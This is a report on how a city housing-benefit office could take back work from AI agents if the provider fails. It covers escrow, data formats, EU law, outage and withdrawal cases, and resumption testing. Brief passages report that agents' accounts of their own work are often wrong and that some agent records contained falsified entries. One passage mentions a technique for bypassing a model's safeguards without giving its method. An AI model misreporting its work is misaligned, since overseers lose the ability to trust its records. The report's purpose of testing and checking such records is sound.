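Traverse Legal's *What Is a Software Escrow Agreement and Why It Safeguards Business Continuity* describes several levels of verification. At the lowest level, the escrow company checks that the files exist and match a list, which doesn't show that anyone could use them. At a higher level, it builds the program from the source code. At the highest, it also runs the program in a test environment to check that it works as expected. For the housing office, a check at the lowest level could confirm that a file called "exceptions" is present without revealing that it is empty.

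Lawyers have most often repeated figures from Iron Mountain, a records company that used to sell both escrow and verification. It reported that about 97 per cent of the deposits it analysed were incomplete, and that about three-quarters needed more input from the developer before the program would build. Iron Mountain had a commercial reason to publicise the figures, and customers may have paid for tests mainly when they already had doubts. "Incomplete" can also mean anything from a missing manual to missing code. The figures justify paying for a test, but they are a poor estimate of how many deposits would fail in an emergency.

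When software runs on the provider's servers, more can go wrong, because the customer needs the data and somewhere to run the program as well as the code. SCL's *Making Escrow Work in a SaaS Environment*, published by a British society for technology lawyers, describes an arrangement in which a "continuity partner" takes over the service. An escrow agreement secures the code, an addition to the hosting contract secures the data and the platform, and the customer's contract recognises the partner's right to receive the customer's data. The lawyers who devised the arrangement thought it would work but acknowledged that it had not been tested in a real failure. They also expected the cost and the number of parties to limit it to particular cases.

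### What an AI deposit would need

An AI service has more parts than an ordinary program. Besides the weights, the agents need the model's tokenizer, which splits text into short pieces and gives each piece the number the model learned for it in training. A different tokenizer would assign different numbers, and the model would produce nonsense. The agents also need the inference code, which performs the model's calculations.

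The table shows what would happen on Monday if the deposit lacked one item, assuming the caseworkers can still use the city's own payment system.

| Missing item | Could the agents keep running? | Could caseworkers take over? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | No | Yes |
| Tokenizer | No | Yes |
| Inference code | Not until engineers replaced it | Yes |
| Prompts | Yes, but without any of the 40 exceptions stored there | Only partly, because they would apply the standard rules to exempt tenants |
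| Tool connections | They could write text but not pay anyone | Yes |
| Agent memory | Yes, but they would forget promises to tenants | Only partly, because they would have to find the 900 repayment plans elsewhere |
| Pending actions | Yes, but they might repeat or miss payments | Only after checking unfinished payments with the bank |
| Suitable hardware | No | Yes |

A deposit can therefore pass every technical test and still contain almost nothing the caseworkers can use. The weights, tokenizer, inference code and hardware are needed only to keep the agents running. People who take over the work need the prompts, memory and pending actions, which standard escrow terms may not mention because those terms were written for source code.

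Keeping the agents running is also the more expensive aim. A hypothetical model with 400 billion weights would take up 800 GB at two bytes per weight. The city would need at least ten specialised chips with 80 GB of memory each to hold it, and more memory to process claims. It would also need engineers who could run the system, and benefits offices rarely employ them.

The provider may not have the right to deposit the model either. Many AI products run on another company's model, which the provider reaches over the internet. Escrow London's *SINGLE BENEFICIARY SAAS ESCROW AGREEMENT TEMPLATE* has a separate definition for code that the provider doesn't own, and the companion template makes the provider responsible for getting any third-party permissions it needs. A leading AI developer is unlikely to let a small customer deposit its model's weights. A provider that fine-tuned the model may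 hold a file of adjustments, but these are useless without the original model. A provider that builds on a model with public weights avoids this problem, which the city could consider when choosing a supplier.

Still, keeping the agents running for a while can help people take over. Ten caseworkers would need more than eleven weeks to become familiar with all 12,000 files, so three months of continued service would let them take over gradually and compare their decisions with the agents'. Without a plan for this handover, the agents would keep making new promises in the same unreadable form during those three months.

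The caseworkers need the list of claims, the 900 plans and the 40 exceptions, which would fit in a few megabytes and contain few of the provider's secrets. The city can require the provider to send a fresh copy every night, so it doesn't need escrow, which is for things that the provider won't hand over while it is in business.

### What an open format guarantees

A copy is only useful if other software can open it. Here, a file format is open if its design is public and anyone may write software that reads it. Safetensors is a common open format for model weights. The first eight bytes of a file give the length of the header, which lists each block of numbers by name, with its dimensions, number type and position in the file. The numbers come after the header. Any competent programmer can recover every weight exactly, without help from the company that trained the model.

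The format doesn't describe how to combine the numbers into an answer, so the city would still need inference code. ONNX, another open format, also includes the sequence of calculations. With either format, the city could read every weight and still not find the rule about late payslips.

Formats for an agent's state are newer. Letta, which makes one of the memory systems, published a format called Agent File in 2025. It stores an agent's prompts, message history, settings, tool definitions and the memory that is always in its context window, so that a compatible program can start the agent again elsewhere. At launch, the format removed passwords and similar secrets, which is sensible, but it also left out the agent's searchable long-term store. An exception agreed two years ago is most likely to be in that store, so a city that exported its agents in this format could have lost it without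 any error message.

### When a file opens but means nothing

Archivists have dealt with this problem for decades, because they have to keep digital records usable after the people and programs that produced them are gone. Their main framework, the Open Archival Information System (OAIS), is a reference model that became an international standard, ISO 14721. It came from a committee of the world's space agencies, which hold unrepeatable measurements from old missions.

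In OAIS, a stored file is only data. A reader needs representation information, which is whatever turns the data into something meaningful:

data + representation information → information

Suppose the provider exports this line from its database in an ordinary spreadsheet format:

88213, 7, 30, 10, 4

Every spreadsheet program can open the file, but a caseworker needs two types of representation information to use it. She needs structure information to know that the columns are the tenant's account, the plan's status, the monthly amount in pounds, the payment day and the officer. She needs semantic information to know that status 7 means "repayment plan active, do not pursue the debt" and that officer 4 is Mr Patel. With only the structure information, she knows that the plan's status is 7 but not whether she may send a debt letter.

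The explanation may itself need explaining. "Do not pursue the debt" might or might not forbid a polite reminder. To prevent an endless chain of explanations, OAIS requires an archive to define its designated community, the group who should be able to understand the records. The archive has to explain only what this group doesn't already know. Experienced housing-benefit caseworkers would need the meaning of status 7 but not of "arrears", while new agency staff might need both. OAIS also requires that the community can understand the records without help from the experts who produced them, which is close to the definition of legible state.

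The kinds of state in an AI system differ in how much representation information anyone can supply for them. For status codes, the provider can quickly write a complete list of meanings. A learned summary is already in English, but a phrase such as "the usual exception applies" needs a link to the exception. No description of an embedding lets a person read the original sentence, so the practical option is to keep the text as well. For fine-tuned weights, nobody can yet list the operating rules, which are the part that would matter to a caseworker.

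### Switching and export under the EU Data Act

The law may entitle the city to a usable copy even if its contract doesn't. Since 12 September 2025, the EU's Data Act has regulated how customers switch cloud providers. Its term "data processing service" covers most software that customers use online, so it probably covers the benefits agents. Article 25 requires the contract to let the customer move to another provider or to its own computers. The contract can require at most two months' notice. The provider then has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can justify why 30 days isn't technically feasible. After that, the customer has at least 30 days to retrieve its data.

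The customer is entitled to its "exportable data". Article 2 defines this as input and output data, including metadata, that the customer's use of the service directly or indirectly generated or helped to generate. The definition excludes trade secrets and intellectual property of the provider or a third party. The provider can also withhold data about the internal workings of its service where releasing it would put trade secrets at risk. But it must list the categories of data it withholds in the contract, and withholding them must not impede or delay the move.

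The Act doesn't mention embeddings, learned summaries or fine-tuned weights, so a city has to argue from the definition. Its argument is strongest for summaries of tenants' cases, because the city's use of the service generated them and they reveal little about how the service works. Embeddings also come from the city's use, but a provider could argue that they belong to the service's internal workings or would help a rival copy its embedding model. The city's argument is weakest for fine-tuned weights. Its 50,000 past claims shaped them, but they build on a model that belongs to the provider or another company. Article 30 separately exempts providers from handing over digital assets that are their intellectual property or trade secrets.

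For online software with no agreed technical standard, the provider must export the data in a structured, commonly used and machine-readable format. The line of five numbers would meet that requirement. Article 26 also requires the provider to keep an online register of its data structures and formats, which explains how the data is organized but not necessarily what status 7 means.

These rights work best for a planned change of supplier, because the timetable starts with the customer's request and the provider needs staff and working servers to meet it. If the city first asks on the day a bankrupt provider closes, it may have a valid claim that the company can't meet. A city could use the right to prepare, by asking early in the contract for a full list of what the provider would export and what it would withhold.

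### Exit plans under the Digital Operational Resilience Act

EU law addresses provider failure more directly in finance. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since 17 January 2025. Article 28 requires these firms to have an exit strategy for every outside technology service that supports a critical or important function, and to plan for risks including the supplier's possible failure. The firm must be able to leave the supplier without disrupting its business or harming its service to clients. It must document the plan, test it sufficiently, and identify ways to move the service and data to another supplier or bring them back in-house.

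A firm could bring the work in-house by running the same software on its own computers, so DORA doesn't guarantee that people could do the work themselves. But the duty is to be able to carry on, which is harder to satisfy with files alone. If a bank's agents relied on tolerances recorded only in fine-tuned weights, the bank would have to show how it could carry on without the agents, whether or not it had a right to the weights.

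Article 30 requires contracts to provide for access to the firm's data, and its recovery and return in an easily accessible format, if the supplier becomes insolvent or stops trading. Learned summaries probably count as data to return. Embeddings might, but a list of 1,000 numbers is hardly "easily accessible" to anyone without the model that made it. Fine-tuned weights look more like part of the supplier's product than the firm's data.

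A city's housing office isn't a financial firm, so DORA doesn't protect it. The city can still copy these clauses into its own contract, and a supplier that also serves banks will have agreed to similar terms before.

### Portability and return under the GDPR

Article 20 of the GDPR gives people a right to data portability. A person can obtain data that she provided to an organisation, in a structured, commonly used and machine-readable format, and take it elsewhere, for example to move her playlists to another music service. The right is almost no use in the benefits office, because it belongs to the tenant, not the city, and applies only to processing based on consent or a contract. It expressly excludes tasks that a public body carries out in the public interest.

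Even where the right to data portability applies, it covers only data that a person provided. Under guidance that EU data protection regulators adopted in 2017, this includes data an organisation observed about her, such as her activity logs, but excludes what it inferred from them. A model's summary of how reliably she pays would count as inferred, and an embedding probably would too.

Article 28 of the GDPR is less well known but much more useful to the city. It requires a company that processes personal data on another organisation's behalf to delete or return all of it when the service ends, whichever the organisation chooses. A summary of Ms Okafor's case is personal data whoever wrote it, and an embedding of that summary probably is too, given how much text researchers have recovered from embeddings. It is unclear whether fine-tuned weights count as personal data. The European Data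 Protection Board, which brings the EU's data protection regulators together, said in December 2024 that authorities have to judge case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. If the weights did contain tenants' data, a regulator would be more likely to order the company to delete them than to give them to the city.

Article 28 doesn't prescribe a format for returned data. It also covers only personal data, so the provider might not return the St Anne's exception, which concerns a hostel rather than a person. An official who chose "delete" in the contract to protect tenants' privacy would also have told the provider to destroy records that caseworkers still need.

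| Right | Who can use it | Learned summaries | Embeddings | Fine-tuned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Act, export | The city, as a customer | Probably covered | Arguable | Probably not covered |
| DORA, return of data | Financial firms only | Probably covered | Arguable | Probably not covered |
| GDPR Article 28, return | The city | Covered if about an identifiable person | Probably covered on the same condition | Unclear |
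| GDPR Article 20, portability | Individuals, but not against the benefits office | Mostly not covered | Probably not covered | Not covered |

### Builder.ai's insolvency

Builder.ai, a British company that built apps for other businesses and promoted its use of AI, announced in May 2025 that it was entering insolvency proceedings (The National, 2025). The company had closed comments on the announcement, so customers complained elsewhere on its LinkedIn page. One asked what it was doing to give customers the code of finished apps they had paid for.

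In a message published by Silicon Canals, Builder.ai said it was making sure that obligations on intellectual property and data were handled properly. It also said it had owed Amazon Web Services, a cloud supplier, $88 million in overdue bills and had broken the repayment deal it had negotiated. This debt was a separate danger to customers, because if a cloud supplier closes an account over unpaid bills, customers can lose the servers holding their code and data even if they have every right to both.

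It is uncertain what customers eventually recovered. StartupTalky's *Builder.ai Bankruptcy* reported that clients, including an education start-up that had spent $65,000, had lost access to their own code and data. It drew on an account from a founder and start-up adviser, which is weak evidence of how many customers lost access or for how long.

It can also be hard to find anyone to ask. BusinessCloud (2025) reported that two months after filing for bankruptcy in the United States, Builder.ai had not appointed administrators in Britain. About 200 former British staff couldn't claim government redundancy support, because the form required a case number that only formal proceedings would produce. A city that needed an administrator's permission to export its claims could get stuck in the same way.

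### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A financially healthy provider can also stop a service suddenly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, it received a US government order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government was concerned about a way to bypass the model's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality as they connected, so it disabled both Fable 5 and the closely related Mythos 5 for everyone.

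The company's other models kept working. Customers who had stored their own prompts and records could move to one of them, with some retesting and loss of quality. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June and that access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. Customers who reached the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer.

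Fable 5 also came back with a new filter from Anthropic, which stops the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. An office that resumed its agents on 1 July could therefore have found some of its work going to a model that behaves differently, under the same product name.

Escrow would have done little for customers here. Anthropic wasn't insolvent, so no ordinary release event had occurred, and giving weights to foreign customers would presumably have broken the order. Anthropic did keep Fable customers' data for 30 days, but it did so to investigate attempts to defeat its safeguards and didn't present this as a backup. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted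 partners at first, so the risk isn't limited to Anthropic's customers.

### OpenAI's planned withdrawal from Cursor

Developers use Cursor to write code with help from several companies' models. SpaceX bought it in August 2026. On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would end its contract with Cursor under a clause that allowed cancellation after a change of owner. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. The proposed end date was 12 November, which gave Cursor the longest notice the contract permitted, but Cursor would get no new OpenAI models in the meantime.

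Cursor's users had 76 days to prepare and several ways to adapt. International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reported that OpenAI's models handled only about 5 per cent of Cursor's traffic, according to its chief executive, and that developers could connect their own OpenAI accounts or go through Microsoft or Amazon. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* added that Anthropic had promised more computing capacity for its models in Cursor.

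Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*, pointed out that a developer's own account wouldn't restore everything, because several Cursor features depended on Cursor's own connection to the models. It advised developers to check whether their prompts, project rules, tests and agent memory would work with another supplier. Their code was at little risk, since other programs can open it.

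The cut-off never happened. On 12 November OpenAI extended access without setting a new date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with stronger protections on how SpaceX may use its models, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). By then SpaceX had renamed Cursor to Grok Build. The episode shows how differently a handover can go with two months' notice, but not how well customers would have coped without the models. It also shows that whether an office keeps its agents can depend on a contract between two other companies. The city could lose the service because somebody bought its provider, even if it had made every payment on time.

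### When providers retire old models

Planned retirement is the most common way for a model to disappear. Anthropic's policy has been to give customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. In November 2025 it also committed to preserving the weights of such models for as long as the company exists. An old model could therefore be revived to test how it decided past claims. But the commitment would end if the company closed, when customers might want it most. Until then Anthropic keeps the weights itself, and the commitment doesn't entitle customers to a copy or to renewed access.

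OpenAI's retirement of its early models shows what customers have to rebuild when a provider withdraws a model. In July 2023 it announced that a group of older models would stop working on 4 January 2024. Customers who had fine-tuned these models would have to fine-tune a replacement, and would need their original training examples to do it. Customers who had used the embedding models in the group had to process their stored texts again with a new one. OpenAI offered to pay for this reprocessing, but the offer helped only customers who had kept the texts.

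## Testing whether people can resume from the records

To find out whether its caseworkers could run the housing-benefit office from the records, a city has to take the agents away, give the caseworkers only the records that would survive, and see what they can do. Having an escrow deposit, a nightly export and a complete log doesn't show that they could, and neither do high legibility scores for single reasoning traces.

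### How a resumption test works

A benefits office could test people in much the same way as KC and Budathoki tested coding agents that took over interrupted work:

1. The city's auditor picks a date without announcing it and saves the records as they stand. If staff or the provider knew the date, they might tidy the files first.
2. The auditor draws claims and repayment plans at random.
3. Caseworkers who haven't handled those cases get the saved records, but can't use the agents or the provider's dashboard, or ask its staff.
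4. For each case, they write down where it stands, what the office has promised, what they would do next and why. They may answer "can't tell".
5. The auditor compares their answers with bank records, original letters and what the tenants say.

The agents can keep working during the test, so no tenant has to wait for money. The auditor can ask them about the sampled cases, but shouldn't assume their answers are correct, because agents' reports of their own work are often wrong.

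### What to measure

The first measure is the time it takes to resume, which depends on what counts as resuming. Microsoft 365 failed for about 24 hours on 12 and 13 November 2026. The city council in Hamilton, New Zealand, kept its online services closed over the following weekend and reopened them one by one after checks, according to Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?* All the council's services were working by Monday afternoon, days after Microsoft had begun restoring Microsoft 365. No AI agent was involved, but a benefits office taking over from one should likewise count the time it needs to establish which payments went through.

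The second measure is the share of commitments that caseworkers find:

share found = commitments identified correctly ÷ commitments that exist

The third is the number of errors, such as a second payment of the same benefit, a debt letter to a tenant who has kept to her plan, or a reference to a commitment that was never made. The fourth is the number of questions left unanswered. "Can't tell" is a better answer than a wrong guess, and the office can use these questions to see which fields its records lack.

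Averages can make the results look better than they are. In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) gave AI models 739 invented tasks that another model had left unfinished. With the full history, GPT-5.4 met 94.5 per cent of the requirements on average, but it met every requirement in only 57.9 per cent of tasks. A caseworker who gets Ms Okafor's amount right but her payment date wrong may still send a letter that breaks the agreement. The office should therefore report how many cases were entirely right.

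A test should also separate finished work from unfinished work. In 61 of the 181 interruptions that KC and Budathoki studied, the first agent had already solved the problem, so a successor that changed nothing would have passed. In the 110 interruptions where work remained, successors with only the files solved between 13.6 and 23.6 per cent, depending on the model. The best type of record for each model raised this to between 23.6 and 28.2 per cent. Similarly, a regular payment from a benefits office can count as a success because it continues, even if nobody there understands the claim.

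### What a sample of 60 plans can show

Suppose the auditor draws 60 of the 900 repayment plans at random and the caseworkers recover all 60. This is encouraging, but the caseworkers could still be unable to recover dozens of the others.

If the records lacked a share p of all plans, the chance of drawing 60 plans without hitting a gap would be about (1 − p)⁶⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

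(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

Dividing 3 by the sample size of 60 gives an approximate upper bound of 5 per cent, or 45 plans. An exact calculation, which takes into account that there are only 900 plans, gives 42. If the caseworkers miss one of the 60, the bound rises to nearly 8 per cent.

To be equally confident that no more than nine plans were missing, the office would have to check about 230 and find no gaps. At 20 minutes a plan, that would take around 77 hours, or just over a working day for ten caseworkers.

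The arithmetic also holds only if the auditor can draw from all 900 plans. If the auditor samples from the agents' list, the sample can't include plans missing from that list, and the caseworkers may score 100 per cent even though the records are incomplete. The auditor should start from a separate source, such as the bank's list of tenants who make regular payments.

Random samples also tend to miss rare rules. If an exception affects 30 of the 12,000 open claims, a sample of 60 claims has only a 14 per cent chance of including one. The office has only 40 exceptions, so it can test every one.

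### Desk exercises, partial takeovers and full stops

A resumption test can be a discussion around a table, a takeover of some cases, or a complete halt. The staff hours below are rough guesses for an office with ten caseworkers.

| Test | Cost | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk exercise: staff talk through a shutdown | 20 hours | Missing instructions, old phone numbers, nobody with authority to decide | Whether the records are complete and people can use them |
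| Partial takeover: caseworkers resume 60 cases from saved records | 40 hours | Lost promises, unexplained codes, wrong summaries | Whether staff can cope with all 12,000 claims |
| Full stop: the agents halt for three days | 210 hours, plus any backlog | Queues that keep sending letters, lost access, too few skilled staff | Rules that apply only at certain times of year |

Amazon Web Services' *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks* recommends tabletop exercises every three months and full drills every six. It also advises keeping manual instructions somewhere that doesn't depend on the agents, with offline copies, and making sure that more than one or two people can follow them. It claims that full drills catch "everything tabletop exercises miss". This is too optimistic, because the drills take place in a separate test environment. If that environment contains invented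 tenants, nobody will discover that Ms Okafor's plan is missing. The guidance gives no results from actual drills.

For the benefits office, partial takeovers probably offer the most information for the money. They use real records, and a mistake does no harm as long as the caseworkers record their decisions without acting on them. A full stop is riskier because real tenants may go unpaid, but no other test shows whether ten people can keep up with the work. The office could try a full stop just after a payment run, once a partial takeover has gone well.

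### What published drills, exits and outages measured

In the published drills, exits and outages described here, no one measured how well people resumed work from state that an AI system had held. EU law requires banks to test their exit plans, but regular testing seems uncommon elsewhere. Campus Technology's *Survey* (2026) found that businesses say they are ready for failures of AI agents, but few frequently test whether they can recover.

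The published drill with the clearest timings tested a change of AI supplier. Synthetic Users, a company whose AI simulates people for interviews, rehearsed losing both its web host and its AI supplier, OpenAI. *Business Continuity & Technology Resiliency Exercise 2026* (Ventura, 2026) reports that staff switched to Anthropic's models in 38 minutes, against a target of two hours. Ventura ran the exercise and wrote the report, so nobody independent checked the result. The company's latest backup was 42 minutes old, which it considered acceptable. In a benefits office, a backup that old would be missing any promises made since it was taken.

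The Pentagon's withdrawal from Anthropic's Claude was much larger. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred the company's products, with a six-month phase-out. *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report in Military Times, quotes an official who said staff were doing some of Claude's work, such as searching large data sets, by hand in Microsoft Excel. Developers expected to lose agents they had built, and some staff delayed the change. A senior official told Vincent (2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*) that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other AI suppliers by September. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that the department later confirmed it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

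The official told Vincent that the transition had "been great", but none of these reports gives an error rate or says what staff couldn't reconstruct. The work in Excel is the closest example of people resuming a function, but the only evidence for it is one anonymous remark.

Outages are complete, unplanned shutdowns, and they have become common. Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) reports 51 major disruption days across leading AI services in the first quarter of 2026, up from six a year earlier. A day counted as a major disruption if users reported more than ten times the normal number of problems with a service. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all had failures that lasted two to three hours, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. An office can wait out a failure that short, so it learns little about whether its staff could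 take over.

The cyber-attack on Hackney Council is the most detailed case from a housing-benefit office, though it involved no AI. Council officials told the Hackney Citizen that the council had paid wrong amounts to some people whose circumstances or bank details had recently changed (*Cyber attack*, 2021). The council also had to estimate how much rent its tenants owed, and was late with discretionary housing payments it had been processing when the systems failed (Hackney Gazette, *Council cyber attack has delayed payments to people self-isolating, report reveals*). A resumption test should include plenty of cases like these, in which something is changing or unfinished.

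Hackney sometimes started again instead of resuming. From October 2021, everyone on its housing register had to make a new application, according to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *London Borough of Hackney (21 011 226)*. The council was introducing a new allocations policy then, so the attack may not have been the only reason. Sources told Inside Housing that some of the council's systems ran on makeshift tools resembling spreadsheets for almost three years. A test that checks only whether the office is open would count Hackney as recovered.

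### Whether another AI system could read the records

One could argue that the problem is overstated because people don't need to read the records themselves. If the provider's agents stop on Friday, another company's model could go through all 12,000 files over the weekend, list the repayment plans and answer caseworkers' questions in plain English, linking each answer to the original document. KC and Budathoki's coding agents made good use of logs too long for a person to read comfortably. Models also keep improving, so next year's may easily read records that today's can't.

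However, AI readers still make many mistakes with long agent records. Researchers often test them by supplying the record of a failed task and asking which step caused the failure. In *FALAT* (2026), the best model working alone identified the exact step in 18.9 per cent of the harder records, and a specialised search method raised this to 29.1 per cent. That method answered the easier question of which agent was at fault correctly 73.0 per cent of the time. *DeFA* (2026), a newer method, found the exact step in 52.7 per cent of one set of records, but in only 17.2 per cent of the longest, which had 33 to 130 steps. Many agents' records are that long; the typical coding session that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined had 59 actions.

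*Who Broke the System?* (2026) offers the explanation that a long history full of irrelevant material dilutes the evidence of the failure. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) found that models overlook factual errors and policy breaches, especially when these are small or buried in long text. A wrong payment date in a case history is one such error.

Finding a repayment plan should be easier than finding the one step that ruined a task, so these percentages don't predict how many of the 900 plans a model would miss. But the difficulties also appear outside the laboratory. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they depended heavily on AI readers they often found unreliable, and that some of the records they examined contained falsified entries.

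Li and colleagues' results suggest that much of the difficulty lies in working out the current state from past events. When they gave GPT-5.4 the correct current state, the share of tasks in which it met every requirement rose from 57.9 to 85.3 per cent. The share was 52.1 per cent with notes that had separate entries for facts, commitments, past actions and remaining work, and 42.8 per cent with prose summaries. The tasks were artificial and no people took part, but the results are a reason to prefer an up-to-date list of commitments to a log that somebody has to interpret later.

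Even with good notes, the models sometimes repeated a completed action. In 19 tasks, the notes explicitly recorded that an earlier agent had changed a customer's address, but the six models changed it again in 2 of 114 attempts. This mistake is harmless for an address change but would not be for a payment.

An AI reader cannot recover a promise that nobody recorded, and a city that relies on one also depends on another supplier. The reader can still save a lot of time if people check its work. The office could run its partial takeover twice, with different caseworkers and the same 60 plans, and let only one group use the reader. If that group finds 58 plans and the other finds 45, the reader is worth having, and the city also knows how many more plans caseworkers would miss without it.

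### Whether human-run offices are any better

The other argument is that AI state is easier to preserve than human memory. A city can copy an agent's files, memory and log exactly, but it can't copy what a retiring caseworker knows. If the agent's model is still available, the city can start the agent again, ask it about any claim, and give it invented claims to see what it does. KC and Budathoki ran 2,172 takeovers from the same 181 saved points, using three successor models and four kinds of record, which is more thorough than any interview an office could hold with a former employee.

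Human-run organisations also lose knowledge they need. After a long outage at AWS in October 2025, the cloud specialist Corey Quinn argued that departures had left the company without staff who remembered the odd causes of earlier failures. Landymore's *AWS Outage That Took Down Internet* quotes him as saying that you can't hire "the person who remembers". This is commentary, and it doesn't show that former staff would have solved the problem sooner. But an office whose caseworkers remember their promises without recording them is no better in this respect than one run by agents.

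To question a copied agent, the city needs the agent's software and usually its model, and it may lose access to them when the contract ends. Even if the city can run the copy, it still has to check the answers against the records. If people can't read the original agent's memory, they won't be able to read the copy's either.

Scale also matters, because when an AI service ends, all 12,000 claims lose their handler on the same day. Staff in an ordinary office usually leave one at a time, and their colleagues still know some of the cases and can teach a newcomer. Hackney, by contrast, kept its staff but lost its systems, and it still took more than a year to deal with some claims.

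Some evidence suggests that people can take over AI-assisted work as easily as any other. *Echoes of AI* found no reliable difference in how efficiently new developers extended code written with and without AI assistants, and in some respects the original developer's skill mattered more than the use of AI. But human developers had supervised the assistants, and the new developers received finished code that contained no hidden commitments, such as promises to tenants.

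A benefits office can make the comparison itself. The auditor could give caseworkers 60 repayment plans that agents had managed and 60 that an absent colleague had. The caseworkers would get no help from the agents or the colleague. If they miss six in each group, the office's records are poor whoever keeps them. If they miss six of the agents' plans and one of the colleague's, the AI system is a likely cause, provided the plans were similarly complicated.

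AI state is easy to copy, which also makes these tests cheaper. The city can restore one Friday's records on a separate computer, with payments and letters switched off, and have several groups of caseworkers take over the same work. One group might get the full log, another the agents' summaries, and a third a list of commitments. The city would then know which records to require from its provider before it renews the contract.
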